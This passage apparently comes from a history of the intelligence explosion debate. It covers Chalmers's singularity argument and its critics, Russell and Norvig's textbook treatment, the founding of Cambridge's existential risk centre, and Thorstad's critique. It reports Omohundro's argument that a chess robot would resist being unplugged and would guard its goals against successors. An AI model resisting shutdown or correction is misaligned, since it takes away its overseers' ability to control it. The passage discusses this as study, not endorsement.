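After the Summit, Chalmers presented the ideas in eight other places: the US military academy at West Point, the City University of New York (CUNY), New York University, Delhi, his own university in Canberra, a conference on consciousness in Tucson, Oxford, and the University of New South Wales in Sydney. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Oxford Centre for Neuroethics jointly organised the Oxford lecture on 10 May 2010. Bostrom's institute was more interested in the subject than the other hosts were. At most of the other venues, the audiences presumably came to hear a well-known philosopher, whatever they thought of the singularity. One invitation from a non-profit therefore led indirectly to a good deal of academic exposure that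 the Summit programmes don't record.

People on both sides of the debate also read the paper before Chalmers published it. He thanked Hofstadter, Hutter, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, and Shulman and Vassar of the Singularity Institute for their comments. McDermott later wrote one of the firmly sceptical replies. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published the 59-page article in 2010 and then solicited more than 20 commentaries, so most of the academics who answered Chalmers in print, like Chalmers himself, wrote on the subject because they were asked to.

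### How audiences took the talks

David Wood, who had also attended the 2008 Summit, was delighted by Chalmers's talk. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, remembered sitting "bolt upright" and named Chalmers the star speaker of the first day. He already knew the argument, but he admired the clarity a philosopher brought to it. Chalmers defined human-level AI and the two levels above it, and then compared four ways of making intelligence grow. He called direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard". He thought copying a brain wouldn't extend beyond human intelligence, so he favored evolution inside a simulated world. Learning, which he ranked below evolution, is the method behind the progress that Selman later credited with changing researchers' minds.

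Others at the Summit liked the talk too, though they were less excited about it. Popular Science's reporter, who had been wondering all day what a singularity would look like, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009* that luckily Chalmers was there to explain. Khan, in a Discover post also titled *Singularity Summit 2009*, found the talk "pretty funny" and noted that Chalmers admitted he was an outsider. Chalmers ended by joking that if later machines could reconstruct dead people from the records they left, the best way to prepare was to give talks at singularity conferences.

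The blogger for The New Atlantis, another admirer, objected that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence without finding out what function it should compute. The blogger asked how anyone would do that if neither studying the brain nor ordinary engineering had revealed it. Chalmers could answer that evolution produced human intelligence without anyone knowing the function in advance, which was part of the appeal of simulating it. Kurzweil also replied from the stage that evening. According to The New Atlantis (2009), he disagreed mostly with Chalmers's advice on how to pursue a singularity, and did not argue his case very well.

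Later that year the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak at CUNY's Graduate Center and published a scathing account the next day. He complained that Chalmers extrapolated from the growth of computing power, which is a poor way to predict anything unless you understand what drives the trend. He also said Chalmers refused to define his terms and gave no reasons for his premises, leaving the audience to prove them false. Chalmers attached the proviso "absent defeaters" to each premise, meaning unless something gets in the way, and Pigliucci thought this reduced the whole argument to saying that a thing will happen unless it doesn't.

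Some of this can be checked. Wood's notes show that Chalmers had defined his terms at the Summit, and a reader who commented under Pigliucci's account pointed to the video and said the same. Chalmers may have been less careful at CUNY. The dispute about extrapolation is harder to settle. When Pigliucci raised it in the question period, Chalmers denied having used the word. Pigliucci then asked several colleagues over wine and cheese, and they all remembered him using it several times. But in the published article, Chalmers rejects extrapolation from hardware because he thinks the main obstacle to AI is software. He may have dropped a weak argument after hearing the objection, or his listeners may have misunderstood him. He also limits what can count as a defeater in the article, which at least partly answers the complaint about the proviso.

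Pigliucci's simpler remedy for a dangerous machine was to unplug it. Omohundro had argued the year before that a chess-playing robot would try to stop people from unplugging it.

Pigliucci seems to have been most annoyed that the talk came from a philosopher. He welcomed philosophers who took a serious interest in science, but he thought talks like this gave philosophy a bad name, and he compared Chalmers unfavourably with fans at a *Star Trek* convention. Chalmers had guessed that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off, and Pigliucci made that objection to Chalmers's own talk.

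Pigliucci also had the impression that few people in the room thought much of the argument. His own hostility to it may have coloured his view of their reactions, but a difference between the two audiences is plausible. Wood had chosen to attend a conference on the singularity for the second year running, while many of the people at CUNY had probably come because of Chalmers's work on consciousness. Press reports from the Summit are therefore weak evidence of how philosophers received the talk. Pigliucci's account is better evidence, though it comes from one philosopher at one of the eight later venues.

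### Chalmers after the article

Chalmers continued to discuss the subject after he had published on it. In August 2011 he discussed the singularity with Goertzel and Omohundro at an Australian Singularity Summit in Melbourne. His March 2012 interview with Danaylov included humanity's chances of surviving a singularity and the failure of academics, particularly philosophers, to engage with technology.

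That year Chalmers also answered McDermott and Daniel Dennett, who had both replied to his article by saying that other problems were more important. He argued that if there was even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. That would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment. He granted that all this thinking might not improve the outcome, but said that nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

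His later appearances are consistent with this. He joined the Asilomar panel on superintelligence in 2017. Integral Life's *Debate Analysis* covers a debate he took part in, prompted by the essay collection *Possible Minds*, on whether superintelligence is impossible. He began by saying he was "on the side of possible". In the 2020s he has returned to consciousness, the subject that made his name, and has written more about whether AI systems could be conscious than about whether they might destroy us.

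### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell asked early on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, but he took a long time to become worried about the answer. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) traced the question to David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*. When he read it, he had recently moved from Birmingham to Berkeley, as Lodge's fictional academics do, and felt that he ought to pay attention. In one scene, a young literary theorist at a big conference asks a panel of leading figures, "What follows if everyone agrees with you?" They are dismayed because they have been mainly interested in winning the argument. It occurred to Russell that one could ask the leading figures in AI a similar question.

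In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its final section was called "What If We Do Succeed?" and, as Russell later acknowledged, reached no firm conclusions. The third edition, published in 2009 but dated 2010, covers the subject at much greater length. It discusses six risks. The first five, which include unemployment and loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reprints some of the passages.

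Russell and Norvig asked whether an AI system is riskier than ordinary software, and gave three reasons why it might be:

- It may be wrong about the state of the world. A missile defence system might detect an attack that isn't happening and launch a counterattack.
- Its designers may give it the wrong utility function. If the goal is to minimise human suffering over time, the best plan is to kill everyone as soon as possible, since people manage to suffer even in paradise.
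- Its learning may turn it into something nobody intended. They considered this the most serious of the three, and the only one unique to AI.

They introduced the third with Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, including the condition about control that Chalmers left out. They pointed out that a machine's goals can go wrong whether they stay fixed or change. A powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the day would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine free to update its morals might read that people think it acceptable to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and apply the same reasoning to us.

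Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Omohundro's paper on the chess robot, and concluded that even a program meant only to play chess needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* shows that their first chapter also mentions the 2008 AGI conference and calls Friendly AI a concern. Omohundro's argument was in the field's leading textbook, which by MIRI's count 1,200 universities used, less than two years after his short workshop talk in Memphis. Nothing else from the conferences reached so many students so quickly. Norvig might have come across the argument at the 2007 Summit, where he and Omohundro both spoke, but this is a guess.

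Russell and Norvig's citation of Yudkowsky doesn't prove that they had absorbed his work. They wrote that he saw the challenge as one of "mechanism design", which means designing rules that lead agents with different interests to a good result. One internet forum reader who knew both texts thought that Yudkowsky hadn't claimed this, and that Russell and Norvig had either misread him or quietly substituted their own view. Because they wrote the section together, it also isn't a reliable guide to what Russell alone believed.

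By his own account, Russell was not yet convinced in 2010. He remembered that many people had begun to consider whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders". By 2013 he thought the issue belonged in mainstream AI research and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't say what changed his mind. A few pages later he describes how, from about 2011, deep learning brought dramatic advances in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation. Those advances may have helped change his mind, and Selman's story about his colleagues would support that, but Russell doesn't make the connection himself.

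In November 2013 he gave a talk at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London, to an audience made up mostly of retired people. He offered five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity:

1. Everyone dies, for instance in an asteroid impact or a pandemic.
2. Everyone lives forever.
3. People learn to travel faster than light.
4. A superior alien civilisation visits.
5. People invent superintelligent AI.

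He chose the fifth, because it could help prevent the first and bring about the second and third. It also resembled the fourth, except that it was much more likely and people had some influence over it. He asked his listeners to imagine the pandemonium if aliens announced they would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and to compare it with the response to AI.

Russell recalled this as the first time he had tried out his ideas in public, but he had already organised and spoken on that August's IJCAI panel in Beijing. He may have meant the general public, or forgotten the order. Other people's dates for his interest differ even more. TIME's *Stuart Russell* dates his preoccupation with the question to about a decade before the profile, while *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, a report of a lecture in Cambridge, describes him as having thought about it for over 20 years. Both can be true if he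 asked the question in the 1990s and became preoccupied with it around 2013.

Russell committed himself publicly in April 2014, when he and the physicists Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek and Stephen Hawking reviewed the film *Transcendence* for the Huffington Post and used a line from the Dulwich talk. He watched the film in a Boston cinema and shrank down in his seat when activists worried about superintelligence shot a Berkeley AI professor on screen.

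### Huw Price and the Cambridge centre

Huw Price, like Chalmers, knew of the intelligence explosion long before he did anything about it. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) described sharing a taxi in the summer of 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. When Price asked what he was working on, Tallinn said that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as of heart disease or cancer, and that he spent much of his time trying to improve the odds. Price had never met anyone who treated the idea as so urgent, let alone someone in the software business with his feet "so firmly on the ground".

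Price and Tallinn were sharing a taxi to a conference dinner, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes*. The conference brought them together, but Tallinn's character and profession impressed Price. The same argument from a fellow philosopher might well not have persuaded him.

Price was then about to move to Cambridge as the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, who had been warning for years that technology might threaten human survival and was mainly concerned about biotechnology. Price introduced Rees to Tallinn, and the three of them proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. REF 2021, the British government's assessment of university research, dates the centre's founding to November 2012. That date is a little early, because the University of Cambridge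 announced the centre as a proposal, and Price wrote in January 2013 that he was still working to establish it.

Price wanted the centre partly because Cambridge could lend the risks respectability. He told the university that if the risks were real, leaving them outside "serious" investigation merely because they sounded like science fiction would be an additional danger. Some people were unconvinced. BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement* compared the founders to the satirical songwriter Tom Lehrer "without the humour", and a Cambridge zoologist told Price that designer bacteria worried him far more than AI, which seemed comparatively far-fetched.

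Price claimed no great expertise and had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's degree of pessimism. His argument began with the limits on human brains, which have to fit through a birth canal, run on about 1,000 calories a day and evolve from existing structures. Humans dominate the planet because of what these brains can do. A machine without those limits might do the same things much faster and better, and Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that humans would fare reasonably well after that change.

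Price replied to people who said that machines would never really be intelligent that what matters is what a system does. Nobody expects an automated furniture factory to write philosophy, but it could still be lethal if it took over resources that people need to live. He asked sceptics who thought AI could get only as far as a fish or an early mammal what biology did next that no machine could do. These are good replies to someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, but they don't help much in working out when it might arrive, which Price left open.

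Price told the story of the taxi within about eighteen months, so his memory of it should be better than Russell's memory of a novel from the 1980s. Even so, his accounts already differed, though in a way that hardly matters here. In the newspaper essay, Tallinn put the chance of dying from AI as high as that of dying from heart disease or cancer. In the university's announcement, Price quoted him as saying that in his pessimistic moments he felt *more* likely to die from AI than from either.

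### Murray Shanahan

It is harder to say why Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, took up the subject. Until 2000 he worked on classical AI, which represents knowledge in symbols and reasons with logic, then turned to the brain and its relation to the body, according to Edge's *Murray Shanahan*. He was one of the eight AI researchers who commented on Chalmers's article. Chalmers counted him among those who discussed a singularity sympathetically, and noted that his piece was mainly about what one would be like, not whether it would happen. In 2015 MIT Press published his book *The Technological Singularity*.

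The journal's invitation may have done for Shanahan what the Summit's did for Chalmers, or he may have accepted because he was already interested. His work on consciousness would have been reason enough to ask him. Alex Garland read his book on consciousness while writing the film *Ex Machina* and asked him to look at the script. In an interview for Imperial College London's *Artificial intelligence*, Shanahan said that he still loved science fiction but usually found thought experiments such as Bostrom's paperclip machine more useful. So he knew and valued Bostrom's work, but the interview doesn't show whether that work first drew his attention to the subject.

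AI progress doesn't seem to have alarmed him as it did Selman's colleagues. In 2014 he said that AI researchers should probably start thinking about the existential risks that Hawking and others had raised. But he saw no need to panic, because human-level AI would take an unknown number of conceptual breakthroughs. He noticed that the public worried about the danger much more than AI researchers did, and thought the right level of concern was probably somewhere in between.

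## Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion and the objections to it

Chalmers tried to show step by step that superintelligent machines would be built, using an argument with three premises and a conclusion. Price and Shanahan thought such machines deserved attention, but neither set out to make an argument of this kind. Chalmers's argument uses "AI" for human-level AI, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

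1. *Equivalence premise.* There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. *Extension premise.* If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. *Amplification premise.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. The argument leaves open whether this would be good or bad. Someone could accept the whole argument and still look forward to the result, as Moravec did.

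"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thought "within years" would also be reasonable. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods. These estimates are more cautious than those of earlier writers. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half. The long time spans make the argument much easier to defend, since a few disappointing decades in AI research are hardly evidence about the next three centuries, but they also make it less useful to someone deciding what to do this year.

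A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would count, and so would a decision to stop. The definition leaves out some things that might prevent superintelligence, because the argument would be trivial if it covered them all. For example, if more intelligent machines turn out to be no better at design, that makes the amplification premise false rather than counting as a defeater. Chalmers admitted in a footnote that the distinction isn't sharp, since a shortage of resources might stop a system from using a capacity or might mean that it never had the capacity. He thought this would matter little, but the issue comes up again in recent work on whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion.

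### Support for the three premises

Chalmers gave two arguments that there will be human-level AI. The first was that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that a successful emulation would be AI. Whole brain emulation means simulating a brain on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

Philosophers had been attacking claims like these for decades. J. R. Lucas had used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose had argued that no computer could emulate human thought, while John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might lack a mind. Chalmers replied that his argument doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, engineers might still build a device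 that uses the same processes. In reply to Searle and Block, he defined intelligence by behaviour alone. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. The definition is fair because his argument concerns the consequences of AI, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a machine has a mind.

Chalmers took more seriously the remaining objection that something nonphysical might influence the brain and that people might be unable to copy it. He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he saw little evidence for this form, though he did not regard the matter as settled.

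The other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers conceded that every method of building AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that some of the failed predictions had been reasonable at the time. He thought this should make anyone more cautious, but that on balance the considerations still favoured AI being possible eventually.

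To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers introduced the idea of an *extendible method*, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer.

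Brain emulation doesn't fit the argument easily, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Chalmers thought emulations could still help, for instance by running on faster hardware or in large groups and doing the research that leads to an extendible method. He thought anyone who rejected the extension premise would have to claim that humans are about as intelligent as anything can be, or that human-level intelligence happens to be the most that humans can create.

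The amplification premise is Good's argument written as a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its creator, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. A system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. If each system in the series can create a significantly more intelligent one, then, absent defeaters, AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and enough repetitions lead to AI++.

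Most of this is true by definition. The substantial assumption is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have made. Chalmers called this a *proportionality thesis*, meaning that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He added that a system less intelligent than a human might in principle start the same series if it could improve itself or design better systems.

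### The proportionality thesis in numbers

Suppose that superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase over human intelligence, a figure Chalmers used as an illustration. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, that increase takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

Now suppose that returns diminish, so that the first generation gains 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The cumulative product is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never passes about 1.21.

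| Generation | Level if every gain is 10 per cent (human = 1) | Level if the gains halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 106.72 | 1.21 |

An observer who saw only the first generation could not tell whether the series would lead to superintelligence or to machines only about a fifth more intelligent than people.

Growth without a ceiling isn't enough either. If the first gain were 10 per cent and later gains were a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, intelligence would eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold increase would take more than 10 billion billion generations. Chalmers's argument needs the proportionality thesis to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, which is 49 for a hundredfold increase if every gain is 10 per cent.

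If each generation took two years, 49 generations would take 98 years, which stretches "within decades". Chalmers relied here on the extra assumption that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than human brains. If each generation also worked twice as fast as the last, as in the calculation he had enjoyed on Yudkowsky's website, all 49 would fit into four years. He treated this "speed explosion" as a separate idea, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or vice versa.

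### A version without intelligence

The argument assumes that intelligence is a single thing measurable in any system. Its conclusion also depends on the scale, because growth that looks explosive on one measure can look modest on a logarithmic one. Chalmers limited the argument to measures that agree reasonably well with people's intuitive judgements, and then offered a version that doesn't mention intelligence.

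The argument uses two capacities, G and H. G is *self-amplifying*, which means that people can create systems with more G than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is some capacity we care about, and a large enough increase in G always increases H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning.

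Let G′ be the highest level of G that a given system can create. Suppose people create AI₁, with δ times their own level of G, where δ is greater than 1. Because G′ rises at least in proportion to G, AI₁ can create a system with at least δ times its own G, and so can each of its successors. If there are no defeaters, G explodes, and H does too, though it may lag behind. With δ at 1.1, a hundredfold increase in G again takes 49 generations. If H reaches the desired level only when G has grown a thousandfold, it takes 73 generations to get there.

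The link between G and H is doubtful for some capacities. Chalmers did not think that better designers would be happier, but he thought it somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. So he allowed G to correlate with the ability to *create* systems with H.

This version is better because it shows what someone would have to measure. Nobody knows how to score a machine and a mouse on a common scale of intelligence, but people can test programming ability. The argument still includes the proportionality thesis as part of the definition of a self-amplifying capacity, so anyone who doubted the thesis about intelligence can also doubt it about G.

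### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers then considered how an intelligence explosion might fail to happen. *Structural obstacles* would mean that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, but he thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to one. People might be unable to make anything more intelligent than themselves, though his arguments for AI and AI+ gave him some reason to doubt this. Returns might also diminish, as in the right-hand column of the table, and he considered this perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

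Chalmers answered the objection about diminishing returns by arguing that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. As evidence, he said that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems relatively small, but it was the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". He also considered the objection that small improvements might lead to a dead end, as a climber who always goes uphill may end up on a minor peak. He replied that a designer can look across the valley and leap to a higher hill, and that there are an enormous number of routes.

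*Correlation obstacles* would let some capacity explode without any growth in the capacities we care about. Machines might keep getting better at programming, for example, without getting better at science, war or making peace. Chalmers called this a substantive open question but expected enough correlation to make an explosion interesting.

*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters in Chalmers's argument. Some are situational, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of resources, but Chalmers expected there to be enough energy for many generations of AI+. Other obstacles are motivational, in that people may not want to build such machines or may forbid them. When he raised the possibility of a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the US government would not try to stop AI, because a foreign power might then develop it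 first.

Chalmers suggested that the machines might also decline to build successors, because they could be intelligent enough to see that doing so was against their interests. Omohundro's argument about goal protection supports this, since a machine that wants to preserve its goals has reason to be careful about creating a more powerful machine that might not share them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacles, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any.

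### The 2012 symposium

Awret (2012), who guest-edited the commentaries on Chalmers's article, recalled in *Introduction* that he and Chalmers discussed the idea at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Chalmers had given a plenary talk on the singularity there. Awret and Chalmers received enough invited and submitted commentaries to fill two issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.

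In his reply, Chalmers counted 26 contributions. Their 28 authors were nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, two writers, Shulman of the Singularity Institute, and one person from each of eight fields, including economics, neuroscience and psychiatry. Chalmers sorted the articles by their attitude to a singularity and hedged some of the numbers with "about".

| Attitude | Articles | Authors |
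|---|---|---|
| Endorse the claim that a singularity is likely | 4 | Hutter, Kurzweil, Schmidhuber, Tipler |
| Lean that way or discuss it sympathetically | 11 | Blackmore, Broderick, Corabi and Schneider, Dainton, Goertzel, McCorduck, Shanahan, Shulman and Bostrom, Steinhart, Voorhees, Yampolskiy |
| Mildly sceptical | 3 | Dennett, Hanson, Prinz |
| Wholly sceptical | 7 | Aleksander, Bringsjord, Greenfield, Heylighen, McDermott, Nunn, Plotnitsky |

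These add up to 25. Chalmers did not place the article by the philosopher Richard Brown, which is about consciousness.

None of the nine philosophers was among the four who endorsed the idea of a singularity. Five were sympathetic, Dennett and Prinz were mildly sceptical, and only Bringsjord rejected it outright. Six of the eight AI researchers endorsed the idea or were sympathetic, whereas the AAAI panel had reported overall scepticism three years earlier. A selection effect could easily explain the contrast, because Horvitz chose his panel for its technical work, while Goertzel, Hutter and Kurzweil had already been promoting human-level AI or the singularity for years. The tally also covers only views on whether a singularity will happen, so it doesn't show how many of the authors thought one would be dangerous.

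Only about twelve of the articles were mainly about whether there would be a singularity or AI. Of the seven wholly sceptical authors, Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged with Chalmers's arguments in detail. Chalmers complained that the other four had not really done so. He had hoped to make critics say which premise they rejected, and called the attempt "partially successful".

### Objections to human-level AI

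Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate within the centuries Chalmers allowed, and that evolution may be too complex to repeat artificially. Chalmers replied that he expected people to be able to simulate individual neurons and their connections by 2100. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates". On evolution, he replied that nobody has to repeat its history, because another route to an intelligent system would be enough, and he would be surprised if every route were too complex.

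Shulman and Bostrom raised a subtler problem for the evolutionary argument. Even if evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how hard it was for that intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets. Our existence is therefore compatible with evolution having been almost impossibly lucky, and we can't safely conclude from it that engineers could produce human-level intelligence too.

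Shulman and Bostrom also looked for ways round the problem and, in Awret's account, concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on an earth-like planet is not exceedingly improbable. Some of their evidence came from convergent evolution, such as that of octopuses, which developed considerable intelligence separately from us. Our existence as observers doesn't explain why they did. Shulman and Bostrom also discussed the self-indication assumption, on which a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers. If intelligence evolves easily, there will be many more intelligent beings, so the assumption favours easy evolution. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the assumption.

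He nevertheless decided to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of worries about complexity and observer effects, and to make brain emulation his main argument. This concession had a drawback he did not mention. He had admitted that emulation, as a route to human-level AI, isn't clearly extendible, so his strongest support for the equivalence premise became the method that helps least with the extension premise.

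Susan Greenfield worried that AI would leave out understanding, Francis Heylighen that it would leave out embodiment, and Chris Nunn that it would leave out culture. Chalmers replied that his argument works just as well if intelligence means understanding, and that designers could put an AI in a robotic body among other intelligent systems. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own psychology. Chalmers pointed out that designers could emulate a brain without a theory of how it works, and that learning and artificial evolution might produce an intelligence quite unlike ours.

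Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that AI can never reach the human level, because human minds can do things that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could do. Chalmers saw little reason to believe that human minds can do such things. If they can, he replied, some process in nature must be responsible, and engineers might use that process too.

### Objections to the steps beyond

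Bringsjord also argued that a system limited to what a Turing machine can do could never create one that exceeds that limit, so AI would never lead to AI++. But superintelligence doesn't have to exceed it. Mice, apes and Einstein may all be within the limit, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of what it allows. Chalmers added that an AI that could manipulate objects might use natural processes to build a more powerful kind of machine, even if it could not compute what that machine would do.

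The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the last, as in the right-hand column of the table, the series approaches a limit, so the premises don't lead to AI++. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition, under which every system in the series exceeds its creator by at least δ. Chalmers was right as a point of logic, but the definition doesn't show that such a series is possible. McDermott could instead doubt that the next system in the series will exist, and Chalmers agreed that one could question this.

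McDermott also argued that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would then find new methods. In Awret's summary, McDermott also argued that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable. This is a better objection to "soon after" than to the step itself, since an unpredictable breakthrough may come eventually, but nobody can promise it within decades.

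As a fallback, Chalmers argued that even if machines came close to the limit of intelligence, there could be many of them and they could be very fast. He asked readers to imagine a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved in five years. Even if such a being were not as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, he thought, it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

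The philosopher Jesse Prinz predicted a defeater. If a singularity is likely, he argued, superintelligent beings have probably already created many simulated worlds, and we are probably living in one. Our creators would then destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers thought that most simulations would run unobserved, as when a scientist leaves a program running overnight and looks only at the statistics. Such simulations would pose little threat to their creators, who would have no reason to end them early. Prinz also thought we might destroy ourselves by more ordinary means, such as disease or weapons. Chalmers had no objection to this, because his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters.

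Hanson did not deny any premise but found the conclusion too weak to matter. He argued that rising IQ scores (about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect) and cultural development would, if left alone, eventually lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers answered that Hanson had ignored the time limit. At three points a decade, IQ scores would rise 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today, but the gap would be far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse.

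According to Chalmers, Dennett's only concrete objection was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on the correlation he had called an open question.

Among the enthusiasts, the physicist Frank Tipler claimed that the laws of physics require a singularity, and Jürgen Schmidhuber claimed that his "Gödel machines", programs designed to rewrite themselves, were well on the way to one. Chalmers said he lacked the expertise to assess either argument fully. He was wary of Schmidhuber's claim because the working versions of the machines lagged far behind the theory, and he advised some caution when AI researchers make bold claims for their own frameworks.

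### A neglected assumption

Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and it was "a mild disappointment" to him that none of the commentators focused on the thesis. This may be slightly unfair to Aleksander. According to Awret's summary, Aleksander argued that designing a machine that can design machines as well as itself is much harder than Chalmers imagined, and that increases in intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Chalmers's account of Aleksander's article leaves this out.

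The sharpest challenge Chalmers described came from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley, who adapted Good's argument. The teacher defined a superteacher as one whom we teach to be better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, although the reasoning looks the same as Good's. Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and noted that the limits of the brain may make returns diminish. He thought a defender of Good could argue that AI design is different. That would require evidence about how AI design works, which the form of the argument doesn't supply.

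### Thorstad's critique

Twelve years later the philosopher David Thorstad examined the assumption at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but denied that their intelligence would then grow fast enough for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

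He objected to Chalmers's Turing example because it comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, when there were plenty of easy discoveries to make. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet they did not design computers. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, or that his machines could design anything. These objections succeed, so the example doesn't show that gains would continue for two generations, let alone 49.

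Thorstad's general case against sustained rapid growth has five parts:

- A claim about decades of extreme growth is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components without limit but not the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
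- Growth runs into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings.

He illustrated the last point with transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years, and few people would say this happened.

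Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is strong. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad thought this could not continue. In an intelligence explosion, though, machines would do the extra research. Progress could then accelerate even as ideas got harder to find, provided that the research effort grew faster than the difficulty.

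Thorstad also invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that rises exponentially. At least one candidate now exists, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of tasks that an AI model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. On METR's software and research tasks, this length has doubled every four to seven months. Computing power has also been growing exponentially, so the measure meets Thorstad's request but doesn't refute his wider point about returns.

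### Measuring the feedback

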